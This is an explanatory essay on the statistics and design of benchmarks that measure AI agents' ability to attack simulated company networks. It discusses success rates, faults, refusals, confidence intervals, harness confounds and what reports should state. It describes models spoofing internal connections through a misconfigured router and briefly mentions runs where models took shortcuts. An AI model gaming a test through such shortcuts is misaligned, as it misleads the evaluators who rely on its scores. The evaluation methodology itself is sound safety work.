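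AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) notes that Zero Energy, unlike The Last Ones, has no planted route to the target. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The models started on an attacking machine with no passwords for the network and no internet access.

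| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) explains that an infrastructure problem unrelated to the test cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The model's success rate is 100% if that run is excluded and 92% if it counts as a failure. Excluding it is reasonable, but 11 successes in 11 runs don't show that the model always succeeds. At 95% confidence, they are compatible with a true rate as low as 76%. If the twelfth run had also succeeded, that lower bound would be 78%.

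The misconfigured router mattered more. It let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so from the start they could reach even the servers that control logins. AISI had missed the error in its own checks.

Mathur quotes AISI as calling this starting point "assumed compromise". Security testers sometimes choose such a start on purpose, to find out what an intruder could do after getting in. The results are therefore good evidence about an attacker with some access to the internal network but no passwords, but they overestimate how often the models would break in from outside. AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and test both starting positions in the next version.

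The error probably doesn't explain why the Astra models beat GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol attacked the same range, so it presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time. But the gap might be smaller if the models began from the intended starting point, because the Astra models could have failed too. According to Infobae, AISI also cautioned that Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different setup.

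AISI lists several other conditions that made the attack easier. No security staff or AI system responded to alarms. Testers had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its release, against software that lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

Other differences from a real company could raise or lower the result. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, real users or old, forgotten systems. A larger network would take longer to search, but careless users and old systems would probably give an attacker more ways in. The goal, a single password hash, was also narrow.

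AISI thinks a better harness, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes the institute as expecting the models' abilities to exceed what it has reported. That is plausible for an attacker who already has some access to the internal network, given how often the models succeeded.

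### Slow agents lose more runs

Like refusals, faults are more likely to end a long run than a short one. If the chance of a fault in any hour is *h*, the chance that a fault will occur before a run of *T* hours finishes is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*.

Assume that *h* is 1%. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, and a run of that length would have a 14% chance of a fault. For GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours, the chance would be 35%. If both models solved the range every time but the tester counted broken runs as failures, they would score about 86% and 65%. The 21-point gap would come entirely from speed. (Actual run times varied, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest took only 5 hours and 18 minutes.)

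A fault rate of 1% per hour is probably too pessimistic for AISI. The two models' 24 runs lasted roughly 700 hours in total, if the medians are close to the averages, and AISI lost only one of them to a fault. That rate is about 0.14% per hour, which would destroy about 2% of the shorter runs and 6% of the longer ones. Because it is based on a single fault, this estimate could be several times too high or too low. A university group with fewer engineers or a less reliable API might have a much higher rate.

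Dropping the broken runs removes the penalty for slowness if a model always succeeds, but it can create a new error if successful and failed runs differ in length. Suppose an agent solves a range in half of its runs, always after 15 hours, and keeps trying until a 60-hour limit in the other half. With the same 1% chance of a fault per hour, 100 runs would produce about 43 successes, 27 completed failures and 30 broken runs. The true success rate is 50%, but the rate among completed runs is 43 out of 70, or 61%. Rerunning the broken attempts doesn't help, because faults are just as likely in the new runs and the long failures are again the most likely to break.

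The error reverses if an agent fails by giving up early. If failed runs end after 5 hours and successful runs take 42.6 hours, faults mostly interrupt runs that would have succeeded, and the success rate among completed runs falls to about 41%.

The tester can correct for this by using the part of each run before the fault. In the example with the 60-hour limit, faults break 14 of the 100 runs before hour 15. Of the 86 still going at that point, 43 succeed, which gives the correct rate of 50%. When successes happen at different times, the tester divides the number of successes at each time by the number of runs still going, multiplies the result by the estimated share of runs that would still have been going without faults, and adds up these amounts.

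Testers who save the range and the agent's history every hour could continue a broken run from the last copy and lose less work. But the restored range has to match the original, including any connections the agent had opened through captured machines. If that isn't possible, the correction above is safer, provided that faults are unrelated to how well the attack is going. It doesn't work when agents tend to crash the range as they get close to the target.

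## Comparing models and reporting the comparison

An error can make every score too low and still leave a comparison between models sound. Let *s* be the success rate a model would have under the intended conditions, and *e* the error that the actual conditions add. The measured gap between models A and B is then

(*s*(A) + *e*(A)) − (*s*(B) + *e*(B)) = (*s*(A) − *s*(B)) + (*e*(A) − *e*(B)).

The gap between two models' scores is correct if both scores have the same error, however large that error is. If the errors differ, the gap is off by the difference between them.

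### When an error cancels

Network size in RangeBench affects models' success rates but has little effect on the gaps between them. Jiang and colleagues placed each attack path in four networks, with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible machines. The extra machines play no part in the attack. Between the smallest and the largest network, the success rate fell by 10.6 points for Kimi-K3, 10.1 for GLM-5.2, 10.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 9.8 for GPT-5.6-Luna. Kimi-K3 led GLM-5.2 by 14.7 points in the smallest network and by 14.2 in the largest. A tester who used only small networks would overestimate every model's success rate in large ones, but would get the gaps between models about right.

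The amount of information in the prompt had a less even effect. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each model completed.

| Model | Entry address and goal | Plus network map | Plus known flaws and required passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 55.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8 | 14.9 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1 | 11.7 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.5 | 6.6 | 23.5 |

With more hints, Kimi-K3's lead over GPT-5.6-Luna grew in points but shrank as a ratio. With the least information, Kimi-K3 scored 10.9 points higher than Luna, or 3.4 times Luna's score. With the most, it scored 32.2 points higher, or 2.4 times Luna's score.

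Odds, the number of successes per failure, are a useful third unit because they account for how little room success rates have to change near 0% and 100%. Kimi-K3's odds were 3.9 times Luna's with the least information, 3.6 times with the map and 4.1 times with the most. The hints raised both models' odds by about the same factor, so there is little sign that they favoured Kimi-K3. A tester who compares the gap between models on an easy range with the gap on a hard one should calculate it in odds as well as percentage points.

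Models tested under the same conditions can still have different measurement errors. In AgentCyberRange, the two-hour limit applied to all six agents but probably hurt the slow ones more. Researchers can test whether an error cancels out by changing the condition for both models and checking whether the gap between them changes, as Jiang and colleagues did with network size.

### Matched conditions or best effort

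One of two defensible ways to compare models is a matched comparison, in which every model gets the same harness, tools, prompt and budget. The result shows which model does better in that set-up.

AISI uses this design for its time horizons, giving every model the same simple harness and 2.5M-token cap. But a low cap holds back newer models more than older ones.

In a best-effort comparison, the tester looks for the harness, prompt and settings that best suit each model and reports its highest score. This shows how far a determined person could get with each model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* takes this approach to harnesses, reporting "best-harness success rates", the rate in whichever harness performed best. This makes sense for judging risk, since a capable attacker would soon abandon a harness that didn't suit the model.

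When testers give each model their best effort, some models get more effort than others. A model tried in four harnesses has more chances of a lucky high score than a model tried in one. As with prompts, the remedy is to choose the harness first and then measure the score in fresh runs. The tester should also spend the same effort on each model and report how much.

AgentCyberRange mixes the two designs. Liu and colleagues matched the attacking machine, the prompt and the turn limit, but ran most models in their makers' harnesses. They set GPT-5.5's reasoning effort to "xhigh" and Claude Opus 4.7's to "max". The gap between two scores therefore isn't a clean answer to either question. Their phrase "matched prompts and budgets" is accurate, but a hurried reader could think that everything was matched.

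If a matched comparison and a best-effort comparison disagree, as they can when the models' budget curves cross, the tester should publish both and explain which decision each one is for.

### How much ten runs can show

Even a well-designed comparison needs enough runs. The success rate on The Last Ones doubled between the two checkpoints (versions) of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested, but with only 10 runs each, that was a rise from 3 successes to 6.

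The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate which true rates are plausible given a small sample. Unlike the simplest formula, it never gives values below 0% or above 100%. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals for AISI's results on its two cyber ranges. One of them, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial site.

| Model | Range | Completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
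| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
| GPT-5.5, later report | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

The intervals for the two checkpoints overlap a great deal, but testing the difference directly is better than checking for overlap. Results of 2 of 10 and 8 of 10, for example, have slightly overlapping intervals, although a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

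Fisher's exact test keeps the total number of successes fixed and calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least as unevenly. For 3 and 6 successes in 10 runs each, that would happen 37% of the time (*p* = 0.37). The 95% interval for the improvement runs from about −12 to +60 percentage points, so the newer checkpoint may be much better or slightly worse. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, a tester would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

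Cooling Tower, which only the newer checkpoint completed, adds some evidence. AISI doesn't state how many attempts the earlier checkpoint had. If it was also ten, Fisher's test gives *p* = 0.21 for this range alone. Across both ranges, the newer checkpoint would have 9 of the 12 successes, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. That is decent evidence of improvement, and much stronger than either range provides alone.

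The two figures for GPT-5.5 show the risk of reading too much into one success. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's first result as 2 of 10. AISI's later post gives 3 of 10, with no explanation for the change. Chance could easily explain the difference, but readers need to know whether AISI made ten new runs, changed the conditions or rescored an old run.

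Digital Watch also reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. All four percentages are consistent with 105 attempts per model, which could be 21 puzzles with five runs each. If so, GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview by three successful runs. In April, AISI had put Mythos Preview's expert-level score at 73%, so a reader who compared GPT-5.5 with that older figure would rank Mythos Preview higher.

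A small *p*-value would make luck an unlikely explanation for a difference between checkpoints, but it wouldn't show that the model was responsible. With 100 runs of each checkpoint, a 30-point difference would be very strong evidence that something had changed. The cause could still be a confounder, such as a new harness, a repaired server or a larger budget.

### Counting independent observations

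Milestones provide more information than a simple pass or fail, but much less than the same number of independent trials would. The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of 32 stages over ten runs, or 220 of 320 stages. If the 320 stages were independent, the 95% margin of error on its 69% score would be about 5 percentage points.

The stages in a run aren't independent, because an agent that gets stuck at stage 12 usually misses most of the later ones. In the published results, three of the ten runs completed all 32 stages, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Even if those seven had all stopped at the same point, the variation between runs would give a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, or 5 stages. The 320 stages across the ten runs therefore provide no more information than about 46 independent stages would.

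This wider margin of error makes Mythos Preview's six-stage lead over Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 stages, less certain. If the Opus runs varied as much as the Mythos Preview runs, the margin of error on the lead would be about 6.5 stages. The safest method is to give each run one score, such as the number of stages completed, and compare the two sets of ten scores.

Some charts show a band from the worst run to the best, which readers can mistake for a margin of error. AISI does this for The Last Ones, and Liu and colleagues do it for AgentCyberRange. Such a band tends to widen as runs are added, while a margin of error narrows. At 100M tokens, AISI's chart has ten runs for some models and five for others. The band for a model with ten runs would be about a third wider on average than the band for an equally consistent model with five.

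Ten runs on one range, such as The Last Ones, can show how reliably a model completes that attack, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform on company networks in general, because every run has the same machines and flaws. A model that happens to be good at exploiting one of those flaws has an advantage in all ten runs.

For a claim about ranges in general, new ranges are worth more than new runs on an old one. If results vary between ranges with standard deviation *b* and between runs on one range with standard deviation *w*, the standard error of the average over *G* ranges with *n* runs each is

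√(*b*²/*G* + *w*²/(*Gn*)).

Suppose *b* is 30 points, *w* is 40 and the tester can do 80 runs in total. Forty runs on each of two ranges give a standard error of 22 points. Ten runs on each of eight ranges reduce it to 12, and one run on each of 80 ranges reduces it to 6.

RangeBench follows the last of these designs, running each model once on each of 1,148 ranges at each information level. The ranges come from only 287 distinct attack paths, each placed in four networks, so Jiang and colleagues treat the path as the independent unit. They use Hoeffding's bound, which requires no assumption about how the results are distributed. This gives a 95% margin of 8 points for each model's score and 16 points for the gap between two models. The gaps between neighbouring models are 14.5, 5.0 and 12.7 points, all within that margin.

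This bound is probably too pessimistic for two of the gaps. A standard large-sample calculation gives a margin of error of about 11 points for Kimi-K3's lead over GLM-5.2 and about 9 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lead over GPT-5.6-Luna. It assumes the worst case, in which each path has the same result in all four networks and the two models succeed on different paths as often as their scores allow. The first and last places therefore seem fairly unlikely to be due to chance, but the 5-point gap in the middle could be.

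Even the 287 paths aren't completely independent. They reuse 213 vulnerabilities, which each appear about four times on average, so a model that can't exploit one of them will fail on several paths.

With only one run per range, a tester also can't tell whether a model failed because it can't solve the range or because it was unlucky. Luck largely averages out over hundreds of ranges, so the overall score is sound, but finding out which attacks a model can carry out reliably still requires repeated runs.

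For its time horizons, AISI accounts for both kinds of variation by resampling. It draws a random set of tasks, with some repeated and others left out, then draws runs within each task in the same way and recalculates the result. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This works for a suite of many tasks, but with only two ranges there are three possible sets to draw (the first twice, the second twice, or one of each), so the method can't show how results would vary across ranges in general.

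### Second place in AgentCyberRange

In AgentCyberRange, Claude Opus 4.7 ranks second by the three-run average but below Qwen-3.7-Max and GLM-5.1 by Pass@1. The next table converts the percentages into numbers of captured targets, assuming that there were 41 targets and that the Pass@1 run is one of the three.

| Model | Targets in the Pass@1 run | Average of the other two runs | Targets captured at least once |
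|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | about 7 | 9 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 | 3.5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4 | 5.5 | 8 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Qwen and GLM did well in the run used for Pass@1 but captured only half as many targets in the other two runs. Claude and DeepSeek did better in the other two. Qwen leads Claude by three targets on Pass@1, which counts only one run. The average includes that run as well as the other two, so it is the better guide when the two measures disagree.

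The average also doesn't establish which model came second. Over three runs, Claude had about 18.5 successes (a fraction because some of its runs are missing), Qwen 16, DeepSeek 15 and GLM 14. Claude had the second-best average in four of the six combinations of hint level and track, and Qwen had it in the other two.

First place is much more stable. GPT-5.5 is first in all 18 rankings (three measures at three hint levels on two tracks). Its only tie is with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on Pass@3 (Max) in the web track when models get the most hints. Kimi-2.6 has the lowest average at every hint level on both tracks. A fair summary would put GPT-5.5 first and Kimi-2.6 last, with the other four too close to rank.

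### What could explain GPT-5.5's lead

GPT-5.5's average in the ranges without hints is 16.7 points above Claude Opus 4.7's. Several conditions differed between the two besides the model.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Could it explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Codex 0.133.0 | Claude Code 2.1.150 | Possibly, since nobody swapped the harnesses |
| Reasoning effort | xhigh | max | Unlikely, since both are high settings and token use was similar |
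| Average use per run | 37.4M tokens, 85 minutes | 40.0M tokens, 92 minutes | Unlikely, since Claude used slightly more of both |
| Refused runs | None reported | 12, excluded | Only if Claude would have done far better in those runs than in the others |
| API and version | OpenAI, dated version | Anthropic, undated name | Unlikely without a serious fault |

Changing the harness is the most plausible way to close the gap, because it has changed scores by similar amounts in other tests. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse in Codex than in Claude Code on the office tasks in *PolyWorkBench*, so moving Claude into Codex could widen GPT-5.5's lead instead.

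On the web track, the same two pairs of model and harness were almost level, at 16.1% and 14.5%, a difference of about 5 successes in 330 attempts. So Claude Code doesn't seem to make Claude worse at security work in general. The gap appears in the longer attacks on the ranges, where an agent has to remember what it found hundreds of turns earlier. Either the model or the way the harness manages its history could cause this gap.

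A tester could investigate this by running both models in both harnesses on only two or three ranges. If the tester chose the ranges where GPT-5.5's published lead was largest, some of those leads would shrink in fresh runs even if nothing else changed, because they were partly luck. The tester should therefore rerun all four combinations of model and harness and leave the old results out of the comparison.

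### Splitting a gap into its parts

To find out how much of a gap comes from the model, a tester can work through four steps.

**Pair the runs by range.** Ranges differ greatly in difficulty, and comparing models within each range removes that variation from the gap. Suppose two models make 20 runs on each of eight ranges, with these success rates in percent (the numbers are invented):

| | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 | R6 | R7 | R8 | Average |
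|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| Model B | 85 | 55 | 65 | 35 | 35 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 38 |
| A minus B | 5 | 25 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 25 | −5 | 10 | 12 |

The 12-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 31 points if the tester treats the two rows as unrelated samples, mostly because some ranges are much harder than others. The margin falls to about 10 points if the tester calculates it from the eight differences in the bottom row, so A is probably better. This paired comparison requires results for each range, which many papers show only in a chart or leave out.

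**Testers should change one condition at a time.** Suppose model A scores 60% in its maker's harness with 50M tokens, and model B scores 36% in a different harness with 20M. When the tester raises B's budget to 50M tokens, B scores 45%, and the gap falls from 24 points to 15. The tester then moves both models to one shared harness, where A scores 54% and B scores 46%. The gap is now 8 points, so 9 of the original 24 came from the budget and 7 from the harness.

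How much of the gap is attributed to budget and how much to the harness depends on which was changed first. A harness with good memory may help most in long runs, so changing the harness first could have given it a larger or smaller share. A's final 8-point lead is the same in either order, because both end with the same conditions, but it depends on which shared harness the tester chose. Repeating the comparison with a second shared harness would show whether the lead is particular to the first.

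**Testers should rescore the failed runs under each rule.** Suppose models A and B each made 100 runs under the final conditions. A scored 54% with no refusals, and B scored 46% with 10 refusals counted as failures. If the tester drops the refusals, B scores 46 out of 90, or 51%, and A's lead falls from 8 points to 3. If B had attempted those 10 runs and succeeded in all of them, it would have scored 56% and beaten A by 2 points. The tester should also rescore runs that crashed or in which the model took a shortcut.

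**A comparison should report whether the ranking holds after each change.** In this example, A stays ahead under two of the three treatments of refusals. With 100 independent runs of each model, the 8-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points. The test therefore doesn't establish which model is better, although the comparison began with a gap of 24 points. If A had stayed ahead by more than the margin of error after every change, readers could trust the ranking without agreeing on the best harness or the right rule for refusals.

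### Tying a score to a date

Scores from different dates may not be comparable, even if the test's name is the same. This problem is worst in tests on real software, where developers fix flaws and researchers publish new ones. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark of this kind, whose targets include phones, databases and hosted services with their normal defences and no planted vulnerabilities.

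Irregular attaches each result to a snapshot, a dated version of the whole benchmark. A snapshot records the challenges, software versions, goals, the agent's starting position and tools, verification methods and scoring rules. A tester can use the latest version of a program to see whether a model discovers new flaws, or keep an old version to see whether it can exploit a known one.

Even an unchanged snapshot can become easier. A flaw unknown in June may have a public description by September, so a model could find it by remembering or looking up the answer. Irregular therefore requires the models being compared to run at the same time, even on the same snapshot, and requires the report to give the date.

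Running two models on the same day gives them the same software and the same internet, but the newer one may have learned during training about a flaw that became public after the older one's training ended. A tester could also list the flaws that became public between the two training cut-off dates and report the gap between the models' scores with and without them. This check would be useful on RangeBench, which uses vulnerabilities publicly disclosed between 2010 and 2026.

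Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on challenges rated Easy, from 15% to 30% on Medium and from 17% to 39% on Hard. Neither model solved any challenges in the top group, Elite. Both models were tested on the same snapshot, so changes in the software cannot explain these gains.

The difficulty ratings look less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular has to predict the difficulty before any model attempts a challenge, because nobody knows the solution. It warns that individual predictions can be wrong and recommends judging a model across the whole suite. The overall gain is therefore more reliable than a claim that GPT-6 Astra has reached a particular difficulty level.

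Simulated ranges need dated versions too. Their software can stay the same, but testers still repair servers, block internet access or add defences. A version number and a list of changes would let readers see when two scores come from different tests.

### What a report should state

Someone who reads a comparison needs enough detail to judge whether the conditions or luck could explain the gap. A report should therefore state:

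- what the score is meant to estimate, and whether the comparison is matched, best effort or a mixture
- each model's exact version, provider and settings, with the dates of the runs
- the harness and its version, the attack tools and the agent's internet access
- every limit on tokens, turns, time and money, and how many runs each limit stopped
- the full prompt, the information it gives about the target, and any tuning for particular models
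- the version of each range, its known faults, and the number of runs on it
- the success measure and its denominator, with separate results for each range
- the number of refused, blocked, broken and shortcut runs for each model, and the rule for scoring them
- a margin of error, and whether it treats runs, ranges or attack paths as independent

The table applies some of these points to AgentCyberRange and RangeBench.

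| Fact | AgentCyberRange | RangeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Exact names and APIs, one with a date; effort settings for two of six models | Model names and temperatures; other settings left at the providers' defaults |
| Harness | Four harnesses, all with version numbers | One shared harness; runtime versions not kept |
| Limits | 500 turns and two hours | 300 turns and one hour |
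| Target information | Three levels, with prompt templates | Three levels, with a description of each |
| Ranges and runs | 8 ranges, three runs each | 1,148 ranges from 287 attack paths, one run each |
| Denominator in the ranges | Not stated (41 targets fit the percentages) | Stated |
| Refusals | 12 by one model, excluded | Counted as failures, number not stated |
| Infrastructure failures | Excluded for affected models, number not stated | Rerun, number not stated for the model comparison |
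| Uncertainty | Range from worst to best of three runs | 95% bounds, with attack paths as the independent unit |

Liu and colleagues give more detail about the agents, so another group could rebuild their set-up fairly closely. Jiang and colleagues are clearer about failed runs and uncertainty, which makes their scores easier to interpret. The most serious omission in both papers is how many runs each model lost to each cause. Another group can rerun a test with a different harness, but it can't recover how often GPT-5.6-Luna refused in the original runs. Both teams could fill most of these gaps by publishing a file with one row per run that lists the model, range, date, milestones reached, tokens used and why the run ended.
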